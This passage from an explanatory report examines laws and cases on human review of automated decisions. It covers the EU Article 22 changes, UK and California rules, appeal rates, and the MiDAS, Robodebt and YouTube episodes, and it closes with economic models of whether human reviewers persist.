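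Parliament also has to agree. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing a privacy campaign group, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favor looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones. As of November 24, Parliament had still not adopted the position needed for negotiations, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing Article 22 therefore still applied at the start of December 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) records EU leaders' target of agreeing all the pending simplification packages by the end of the year, but that target looked out of reach.

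If the contract change becomes law and the safeguards stay the same, a lender could stop using people for first decisions without asking for anyone's consent. Applicants would still have the right to human intervention, but only those who asked for it would get it.

### Britain's right on request

The United Kingdom has already made a broader change through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions by software alone without relying on consent, a contract or a special law. They still need an ordinary lawful ground for using the data, and they must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data.

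A British lender can therefore start from the last row of the table. It has no reason to add a token human review to every refusal, so the Act may make such reviews less common. But applicants who don't know about the right, or don't have time to use it, lose the protection that a person's involvement in the first decision might have given them.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". It requires companies to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can add rules about which kinds of involvement count. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

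### Complaints and oversight under other EU laws

The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to complain about moderation decisions, and Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. These rules cover users who want a post restored and users who reported a post that the platform left up. Small platforms are largely exempt.

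Software that rejected an appeal because the original classifier was confident, as happened with the Al-Shifa video, would not satisfy this rule on its own. How much the supervising staff must do is less clear. If a platform gets 1,000 complaints and a language model drafts an answer to each, the platform clearly complies if a person reads all 1,000. If a person supervises the model and reads only 50, compliance depends on how courts interpret supervision.

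The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system's design. It covers "high-risk" uses, which include judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not detecting financial fraud. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. The organization using the system must give them the necessary training and authority.

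The Act doesn't require a person to confirm each result, except for some biometric identification. A lender could automate 90% or 99.9% of its decisions and still meet the oversight duty, as long as the overseers could intervene effectively. The Act may therefore make a lender's reviewers better without requiring the lender to keep many of them.

The EU has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June. The technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready.

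### Human review of refusals in California

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, though they may still use it to approve care. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make any decision to deny, delay or change care on those grounds, and must consider the patient's history and circumstances.

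This means clinicians have to examine every request that the software doesn't approve, but not the ones it approves. Denials for other reasons, such as a lapsed membership, are more common, but the law doesn't cover them.

In September 2026, California also banned employers from using AI alone to fire people. Here too, the rule requires human involvement only when the outcome is bad for the individual, so it doesn't cover the use of software to award bonuses.

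The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions are more flexible. From January 2027, they apply to businesses that already use software to replace human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. People can generally opt out of the automated decision, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. The rules don't apply to a business that properly involves a person in the first decision.

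A business can therefore have people review every decision at the start or only the decisions that customers appeal. If five in 1,000 customers appeal, reviewing only the appeals means 995 fewer reviews. Most businesses with enough volume to automate will probably do this unless their appeal rate is very high.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under California's regulations, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The UK regulator issued similar guidance on AI before the 2025 Act. It says that reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other factors, and that they need the authority and competence to go against it.

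In a Dutch case that applied such a test, four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

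The burden of proof mattered because the drivers couldn't see how Uber's reviewers worked, so they could hardly have proved that the reviews were a formality. The case is good evidence that a company can fail the test for human intervention even when employees handle the files.

None of these definitions sets a minimum time per case, though time is often the simplest evidence of how closely a person reviewed a case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account, saying the process sped up payment for routine tests and didn't stop anyone from getting care, because the patients had already been treated.

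A regulator can do a similar calculation without seeing any files. If a lender refuses 400 people a day and employs two reviewers for eight hours each, they have at most 2.4 minutes per refusal on average. Some refusals are obvious, so this doesn't prove the reviews are worthless. But a lender that claims its staff weigh each applicant's circumstances would have to explain how they do it in that time. Deliberately adding errors to the cases under review would test the claim more directly, and the law could require companies to report the results.

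### How often people appeal

A right to review on request protects only the people who use it, and most people don't appeal when an American health insurer denies them coverage. The health policy organization KFF found that people with marketplace plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers upheld 56% of the denials that were appealed. In Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for people over 65, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval that year. Insurers at least partly overturned 81.7% of the appealed denials.

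These figures include decisions by people as well as software, so they don't measure the accuracy of automation. They also don't mean that 82% of all Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document.

Many errors can still go uncorrected when so few people appeal. Out of 1,000 denied Medicare Advantage requests, people would appeal 117 and win about 96. If 10% of the other 883 denials were wrong, about 88 mistakes would remain, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

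Appeals are an efficient way to use reviewers. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 10 of them by mistake, and five people appeal, four of whom were wrongly refused. If each review costs $4 and reviewers decide every case correctly, reviewing the appeals corrects four mistakes for $20, or $5 each. Reviewing all 100 refusals would correct all 10 mistakes for $400, or $40 each. But relying on appeals leaves six people wrongly refused, and they may well be the ones with less time, money or knowledge of their rights.

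A lender can raise the number of appeals by putting an appeal button next to the refusal, or lower it by requiring a letter within 14 days. If it reports that only 0.5% of customers wanted a human decision, the figure may reflect the appeal procedure more than what customers wanted. The lender could check by phoning a random sample of people who didn't appeal and offering each of them a review.

### What regulators have punished

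Enforcement so far has often concerned missing explanations and procedures, which are easier to prove than careless review. Italy's regulator fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it gave riders no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 after it wouldn't explain why its software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and good credit. Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures.

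With fines this small, a company could save money by breaking the law. A company that refuses a million people a year would save $4 million by skipping a $4 review of each refusal. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a far larger fine, €825 million against Uber, to Article 22. A fine that large would exceed the savings for almost any company, though the deterrent also depends on how likely regulators are to discover a violation.

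Finding out how automated systems are used often depends on the people affected. In a related case, six Uber drivers requested their data under the GDPR to find out how the platform's systems influenced their work. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec argue that the Digital Omnibus, as originally proposed, would have made both Uber cases harder to win. A company could have refused a data request by claiming that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Uber could also have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts, even though a person could have made the decisions.

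The May draft appears to narrow the first of these problems, because it lets companies refuse only if they can show abusive intent. But workers who have to go to court to see their data may give up before anyone examines the quality of the review.

### The case against mandatory review

Critics of these rights argue that they add cost without making decisions more accurate. The Commission estimates that the Digital Omnibus could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, although that figure covers the whole package, not just Article 22. The field evidence in earlier sections partly supports the critics, since reviewers can make worse decisions than software.

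The figures from the section on costs show how this could happen. Suppose software blocks 100 payments, of which 90 are fraudulent and 10 are legitimate, and a law requires a person to review them all. A reviewer who catches 80% of frauds and passes 95% of legitimate payments would release, on average, 9.5 of the 10 legitimate payments but also 18 of the 90 frauds. Errors would rise from 10 to 18.5. If each review costs $4, each released fraud $200 and each blocked legitimate payment $40, the firm's costs would rise from $400 to $4,020.

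The result depends heavily on the $40, which includes only the firm's loss from a false block and excludes the customer's. Mandatory review would be worthwhile in this example if each false block did at least $421 of harm. Most blocked purchases do far less harm than that, but the figure is quite plausible for a driver who loses the account they rely on to earn a living. This is a good reason for Article 22 to cover only decisions with significant effects.

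If the reviewer phones each customer, the review might cost $10, but the catch rate might rise to 98%, which would lower the harm needed to justify the review to about $143. A cheap review by someone with no new information is the hardest kind to justify, yet companies have the most reason to provide it when the law requires only that a person do the review.

The right to human intervention is meant to let people be heard as well as to make decisions more accurate. Someone who loses a job or a home may want to tell their side to a person who can respond, even if the decision stays the same. A cost calculation can include that benefit only by putting a price on it. People get the benefit only if someone listens, so it doesn't justify having a reviewer who approves the software's refusals without hearing from them.

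### Whether these laws set a floor

A rule that people must review every refusal prevents human review from disappearing as software improves, because the review rate can't fall below the refusal rate. Suppose people refuse 30 and approve 20 of the 50 applications in the lender's review band, and the software refuses another 70. The rule adds those 70 to the queue, so people examine 120 cases, a review rate of 12%. If better software cuts the review band to 10 cases, of which people approve four, and total refusals stay at 100, people still examine 104 cases.

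However, the lender can lower its refusal rate by approving more people at higher interest rates, discouraging weak applicants before they apply, or closing weak applications as incomplete. Whether these practices avoid the rule depends on how the law defines a refusal, and a regulator that looked only at recorded refusals would miss them.

A right to human intervention on request sets a much lower minimum for review. If nobody appeals, the company can comply without reviewing any cases. It still needs someone able to handle an appeal, which may be hard to arrange if it has dismissed its underwriters, since a person who decides five cases a month gets little practice.

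The legal minimum also sets how many cases a company must review but not how thoroughly. A company that has to review 100 refusals can comply on paper in two minutes or spend two days on them. Legislators can lower the minimum, as Britain has done and the EU is considering, or raise it, as California did for firing decisions.

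## Organizations that widened human review after automated failures

Organizations sometimes bring people back into decisions before the law requires it, usually because software has made too many mistakes on its own. YouTube began to do so about six months after it started relying more on automatic removals in 2020. Michigan took 22 months to switch off a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and Australia took about three years to change the online version of Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare payments. The delay depended largely on who was harmed by the mistakes and whether anyone was counting them.

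### YouTube without its reviewers

Normally, YouTube's software flags a video that may break the rules, and a person decides what to do with it. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers find that millions of flagged videos every quarter don't break the rules. In March 2020, the company sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic.

YouTube let software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have left more harmful videos online. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than for other categories, and removals there more than tripled. The earlier formula for a single cutoff without reviewers supports this kind of difference, because the best cutoff falls as the harm from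 a missed violation rises.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline, a news site, and the numbers of reinstated videos come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts first-quarter removals at 5.6 million, while Tubefilter (2020) puts them at 6.1 million. YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled fits the lower figure.

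The 50% success rate for appeals understates the loss of accuracy because it combines the usual appeals with the additional ones. About 160,000 more appeals led to 120,000 more reinstatements, so roughly three in four of the additional appeals succeeded. The average default rate in the earlier lender example similarly understated how badly the extra loans performed.

Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, even though mistakes had become more common, perhaps partly because YouTube stopped issuing strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed. This protected creators from losing their accounts but gave them less reason to appeal. YouTube therefore probably removed more videos by mistake than the 161,000 it reinstated.

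YouTube anticipated the problem, warning creators in March to expect more removals and assigning extra staff to appeals. In September, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that more human reviewers were coming back, as Tubefilter reported. As evidence that mistakes lead platforms to restore human review, the case is weaker than it seems, because the reviewers had left due to the pandemic and YouTube had always described the arrangement as a response to it.

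The change appears to have lasted. YouTube's help pages say that in most cases software still sends a flagged video to a trained reviewer before any action, and that a person reviews appeals. Another YouTube page describes software removing spam and copies of already reviewed videos without human review. The pages don't give a review rate, so the range of videos sent to reviewers could have narrowed since 2020.

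Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos, but a person may still have decided many of those cases. Comparing appeal counts with earlier years also needs care, because in June 2020 YouTube stopped counting disputes over actions such as age restrictions.

### How Michigan automated fraud findings

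Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for benefit fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what the agency did before and after it introduced the system.

The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. It suggested that software recommend a decision and an examiner review it, with a manager's approval required whenever the examiner disagreed. That design would have made it easier for examiners to agree with the software than to disagree, but it would have kept a person reviewing every case.

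The agency went further. From October 2013, MiDAS could handle a fraud case from start to finish:

1. It compared employers' wage records with claimants' reports and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to respond online or 14 days on paper.
3. It applied a fixed set of rules. A missing reply counted as fraud, and so did certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant denied any intent to deceive.
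4. It sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it began the process of seizing tax refunds and then wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. It also did not send doubtful answers to a person for review, so someone who had moved and never received the questionnaire got the same result as someone who had lied.

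An appeal did not always stop Michigan's unemployment agency from collecting money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes Grant Bauserman, who received benefits until March 2014. In December 2014, the agency accused him of misleading it and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It later concluded that he had been eligible for the benefits, cancelled its findings and returned the money.

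CSG had also recommended spreading earnings evenly over a period to calculate overpayments when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. Spread evenly, the wages come to $500 a week, so even with accurate records, the worker would wrongly appear to have hidden $500 of income in each of those seven weeks.

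### The error rate at MiDAS

The most quoted error rate for MiDAS is 93%, which the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats in an explainer on the case. That figure comes from an early, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December. The review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

Later results differed widely. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of the cases reviewed so far that year, from a group of about 28,000. It published the final results in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

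| Fraud findings that nobody had appealed | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided entirely by software | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 85% figure is the best estimate of the error rate for fully automated findings, because it covers all those made from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The agency was reviewing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

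In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had therefore often detected a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it as fraud. Matching the wage records more accurately would have prevented only some of the false accusations.

Investigators did not necessarily cut the error rate in half, because the cases they received may have been different. The court also found that staff could decide fraud cases using the same rules as MiDAS, and an investigator who treats a missing reply as proof of fraud will make the same mistake as the software. The 44% reversal rate among cases that a person had handled supports Ben Green's objection that requiring human oversight is not enough to make a faulty system safe.

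The review also shows that a right to appeal can leave most errors uncorrected. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, while the agency later reversed about 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings. A small random audit would have revealed the problem much sooner, because ten randomly chosen automated cases would have contained, on average, eight or nine wrong findings.

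### Who stopped the automatic findings

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after outsiders had drawn attention to the mistakes. A local television station ran a series on innocent people who had received large fines, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, with exposing the system's flaws. The governor put him in charge of the agency in 2019.

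Official scrutiny mostly came after the switch-off. The US Department of Labor and the state auditor made their criticisms then, according to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the inquiry that produced the 93% figure and then called for a review of every case.

The agency had a financial reason not to look for mistakes. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. In the formulas used earlier, B is what a false accusation costs the organization that makes it. If the organization instead earns money from each false accusation, the cheapest policy for it is to accuse everyone the software flags. This doesn't prove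 that the agency wanted false accusations, but they would not have shown up as losses in its accounts.

### Michigan's new rule and the pandemic

After August 2015, trained staff at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had to review every potential fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement that made these practices binding.

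The Michigan Legislature then passed *Act No. 522, Public Acts of 2016* (2016), which took effect in April 2017. According to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016), the bill barred fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. The unemployment agency would have to examine the facts and decide independently whether a violation was intentional. The Fiscal Agency warned that human oversight could add significant costs and reduce penalty revenue.

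The bill also stopped the agency from using prorated quarterly wages to reduce benefits, and required it to get weekly wage information from the employer before finding that a person had committed fraud by not reporting earnings. These provisions would prevent mistakes even if software made every decision, because they correct the evidence used to make them.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, and the Ford School reports that a $20 million settlement came nearly nine years after the events. The federal appeals court, however, ruled for two supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the notices and appeal procedures violated any clearly established right.

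During the pandemic, the state had the opposite problem. An audit found that it had overpaid more than $6 billion on claims that it should have flagged for review. New claims rose from about 5,000 a week to a peak of more than 388,000, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). At the peak, reviewing 2% of new claims would have meant reading almost 7,800 files a week, more than all the new claims the agency normally received.

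The 2017 rule could not have prevented this, since it requires human review before a finding of fraud but not before a payment. The review it added protected people from false accusations but did not catch false approvals.

By 2023, the state had expanded its fraud unit and hired Deloitte to install software meant to speed up claims and prevent fraud. The political pressure has continued. *Rep. Woolford's Subcommittee Finds Billions in MI Unemployment Fraud* (Rajkovic, 2026) reports state representative Jason Woolford's claim that the governor's administration had turned fraud detection off to pay people faster. Woolford was attacking a political opponent, so the claim needs independent support. Even without that support, it gives the agency good reason to flag more people, whereas the earlier scandal gave it reason to flag fewer.

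In 2026, Michigan launched a new claimant platform, which its director described as easier to use and better at preventing fraud, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. The 2017 rule's wording is not limited to MiDAS, so replacing the software would not by itself allow the state to automate fraud findings again.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

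Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer examined the file and looked for an explanation before the department claimed a debt. Officers handled about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year.

Robodebt removed most of that work to process far more cases. Information Age's *'Crude and cruel': shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the aim was to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department had usually made in a year. At two hours per file, handling about 20,000 a week would take roughly 1,000 full-time officers. The scheme had no such workforce. It relied on income averaging, much like the method CSG had recommended in Michigan, and left recipients to prove that the result was wrong.

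Earnings have more time to vary over a year, the period tax records cover, than over a quarter. Averaging over the year would make a student who worked full time all summer and claimed benefits during term appear to have worked all year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a passage saying that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. Debts based on incorrect or wrongly applied data therefore went out without review. The inquiry also described business rules that could not depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

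*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says that the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year.

This first correction was limited. Averaging would remain in use, with added "proof points" and a larger role for compliance staff, according to an article on The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* page. The requirement for further evidence was the useful change, because staff who merely confirmed the averages would have added little, as in Michigan.

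The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. That is about $2,000 each on average. After the Royal Commission reported, the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations that it addressed, some only in principle. It also said it had created thousands of permanent public-service jobs. More staff make review possible, but these figures don't show what share of debts a person now checks.

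### Appeals, publicity, courts and losses

| | YouTube | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before review widened | About 6 months | 22 months | About 3 years for the online phase |
| Who identified the problem | The company, in advance | Claimants' advocates and reporters | Activists, reporters and legal aid lawyers |
| Who paid first for a mistake | The video's creator | The claimant | The welfare recipient |
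| What supports the new rule | Company policy | A settlement and a statute | A court ruling and government commitments |

An organization can treat a doubling of appeals as a warning only if it tracks the number and wants to reduce it. Appeals were useful at YouTube because the company counted them every quarter and expected them to rise. In Michigan, few people appealed, and some who did appeal still lost money while they waited.

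The Australian government kept the scheme running through almost three years of criticism, so publicity alone was not enough to change it. Court cases were also slow, but they produced rules that a new manager could not quietly drop. YouTube changed its policy fastest and could also reverse it most easily.

Financial losses can prompt an earlier response if the organization that sets the cutoff also bears the cost of mistakes. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, sent more high-risk loans to manual underwriting in 2019, before any collapse forced it to. If defaults stay low after such a change, only a comparison group could show whether the review prevented more defaults or was unnecessary.

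### Why automation comes back

The mistakes that lead to wider review are usually visible for a short time, but the reviewers have to be paid every year. A manager who arrives five years after a scandal sees the cost of the reviewers but few of the mistakes they prevent, and may see hardly any if the reviewers work well.

A surge in cases can also make a reform unworkable before anyone decides to abandon it. When Michigan's claims rose almost eightyfold, the state could no longer maintain a review rate designed for normal volumes. YouTube's difficulty in 2020 came instead from having far fewer reviewers. To keep its review rule through such a shock, an organization needs to decide in advance whether unreviewed cases will go through, wait or be rejected.

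Better software is another reason to automate again, and sometimes a good one. Meta gives this reason for its move to language models. But better predictions would not have fixed MiDAS or Robodebt. Both systems lacked evidence of when people had earned their money, and MiDAS also lacked evidence of intent. A language model given the same averaged wages would have the same gap in its evidence.

### Failures missing from the record

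These cases came to light partly because they were large. A town office that made 40 automated findings a year at MiDAS's 85% error rate would wrongly accuse 34 people, probably too few to attract a national inquiry. False accusations are also easier to notice than false approvals. When U.S. Bancorp capped its money-laundering alerts, for example, no customer had a reason to complain.

Suppose 100 organizations automate a decision and 20 of them make serious mistakes. Five of the failures become public, and three of those five organizations widen human review. Anyone who studied only the public failures would conclude that 60% of organizations widen review after a serious mistake, when the true figure might be as low as 15%, or three in 20. They would also learn nothing about the 80 organizations whose systems worked reasonably well.

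A list of organizations that widened human review is of limited use for comparing what triggered the change. Court cases look effective in such a list because it leaves out organizations that won in court, settled in secret, or paid damages and carried on as before. To find out which triggers work, researchers would need to record the yearly review rate of every organization that automated a certain kind of decision, including those that never appeared in the news.

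## Whether human review settles at a stable level or falls to zero

Few organizations publish their review rates year after year, so the available data don't show whether human review is disappearing. Economic theory narrows the question, and some banks have begun giving reviewers' work to AI, which provides an early test.

On the *stable* view, sending some cases to a person will always cost less than getting them wrong. The number of human reviews should therefore level off above zero as software improves, with reviewers still adding more value than they cost, even compared with the best available machine. On the *transitional* view, better models, higher labor costs and competition will keep reducing the reviewers' work until there is none. Human review would then survive only where a law or a company rule requires it.

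The number of reviews and the value of each one are better tests of whether human review lasts than the review rate alone, which can fall even when the number of reviews stays the same. A firm that reviews 300 of 10,000 payments, and later 300 of a million, has cut its review rate from 3% to 0.03% without reducing its number of reviewers.

### Changing one number at a time

In the earlier cost example, a false approval costs $200, a false block $40 and a review $4. The reviewer catches 80% of frauds and passes 95% of legitimate payments. Each row below differs from that example in one way.

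| Change | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.436 |
| Sharper model | 0.037 | 0.436 |
| Both errors cost ten times as much | 0.015 | 0.482 |
| A review costs $10 | 0.074 | 0.359 |
| A false block costs $10 | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| Equally accurate machine reviewer at $0.10 a review | 0.013 | 0.486 |

A model that gets better at telling payments apart can reduce human review even if the cutoffs stay the same. Suppose 1,000 payments all score 0.10, which falls within the review band, so a person reviews every one. A new source of data then lets the model score 900 of them at 0.02 and the other 100 at 0.82. All 1,000 are now outside the band and no longer need review. But new data can also add reviews by raising doubts about cases the software used to approve, as may have happened in life insurance. The band will empty permanently only if scores keep moving toward 0 and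 1, and ambiguous cases may prevent that.

Higher stakes widen the band, but only toward 0.012 and 0.487, this reviewer's limits when review is free. Human review therefore settles at a stable level only if reviewers are good and losses are large.

Rising labor costs would close the review band slowly. The band closes when a review costs $25. If the cost of a review rose 3% a year faster than the cost of errors, it would take 62 years to rise from $4 to $25. Competition could shrink the band faster. If thinner profit margins cut the cost of a false block from $40 to $10, most of the band would disappear, because it is hardly worth paying someone to save a sale that earns so little.

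Replacing human reviewers with a machine widens the band of scores that trigger a second look. The range of scores grows by only about a fifth, but the strip added at the bottom may contain many payments, since most payments score low. If the old band held 300 payments and the added strips hold 710, second looks rise from 300 to 1,010, and the firm could truthfully report that it checks more doubtful payments than before, even though human reviews have fallen from 300 to zero.

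Human review can be worth keeping after a machine review even if people are no more accurate than the machine, provided they make mistakes on different cases. Suppose a payment scores 0.20 and the machine reviewer clears it. The machine misses a fifth of frauds, so the payment still has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it costs $10 on average, while a human review costs $7.90, including the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The $7.90 figure assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. If the person misses exactly the frauds that the machine missed, the firm pays $4 for a review that catches no fraud.

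### Passing hard problems upward

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why organizations divide work into routine cases and exceptions. Matching each problem with someone who knows how to solve it takes resources, so production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rest.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this hierarchy. In their model, problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and someone with knowledge z can solve every problem up to difficulty z. A worker who gets stuck asks a specialist, called a solver. If each question takes up a share h of the solver's time, one solver can support

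n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. With h at 0.1 and workers who solve 80% of problems, that is 50 workers. If the workers improve to 90%, it is 100. The organization can then employ half as many solvers or take on twice as much work, and the future of the solvers depends on which it does.

Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work worth doing than people and machines can handle. In their model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and firms can run as many as the available computing power allows. If the AI has about as much knowledge as the existing routine workers, people move from routine work to handling exceptions. If it has about as much knowledge as the people who already handle exceptions, some of those people move to routine work. In both cases, the people who still handle exceptions have at least as much knowledge as the AI.

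A fraud team's work may be limited, because customers don't make more payments when reviews cost less. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy in which computing power exceeds the work available. In that economy, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and only the most knowledgeable people keep working, on problems the AI can't solve.

These results require the AI's knowledge to stay below 1, so that there are always some problems it can't solve. Even that doesn't guarantee people a role. Suppose the AI solves 97% of 10,000 problems and the best person could solve 99%. The AI leaves 300 exceptions, of which the person can solve 200. If the AI improves to 99%, it still leaves 100 exceptions, but the person can't solve any of them, so human review would no longer serve a purpose.

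The hierarchy also relies on workers recognizing when they are stuck. Fraud software often fails to flag an unfamiliar kind of theft as a case it can't judge. No one in the hierarchy is assigned to audit work at random.

### Knowledge that cannot be ranked

People have better prospects if they and the AI know different things. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), each problem makes demands on two skills, and solving it requires meeting both. For example, deciding whether a payment is fraudulent might take skill with records and skill with customers. Suppose the AI can meet 90% of the demands on the first skill and 50% on the second, while the person can meet 50% on the first and 90% on the second. If the two demands are unrelated, each solves 45% of problems alone. Trying one and then, if that fails, the other solves 65%. Combining their knowledge solves 81%, including some problems that neither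 could solve alone.

The person's role lasts only as long as they have an advantage over the AI. If the AI learns to question customers as well as the person can, the person adds nothing. In the trade-credit experiment described earlier, more data on the private companies without social media accounts might have removed the benefit of human discretion.

Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason for keeping people involved. They consider a manager who can give the final decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the manager wants, but the person can learn more about the options with effort. Giving the person authority encourages that effort, so a manager who wants it is more likely to let the person decide and will invest less in making the AI reliable.

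Suppose a loan officer's inquiries add $10 to the value of the average decision, but the officer is too lenient, which costs $6. If the officer would make inquiries only when given the final say, the lender gains $4 by leaving the decision with the officer. Once the AI can supply half the information, the inquiries add only $5, less than the leniency costs, and the lender should let the AI decide. The argument supports a lasting role for people who investigate, but not for reviewers who only confirm the software's recommendation.

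### AI investigators at banks

Starling, a British bank, appears to have gone furthest in finance toward automating alert review. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*, its AI agent investigates a money-laundering alert, writes up the evidence and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. In the earlier example, analysts spent 1,200 hours a month on 600 alerts. At 17 seconds each, the same alerts would take less than three hours. A bank with such an agent no longer has a staffing reason to keep its alert cutoffs high, so it could examine far more transactions.

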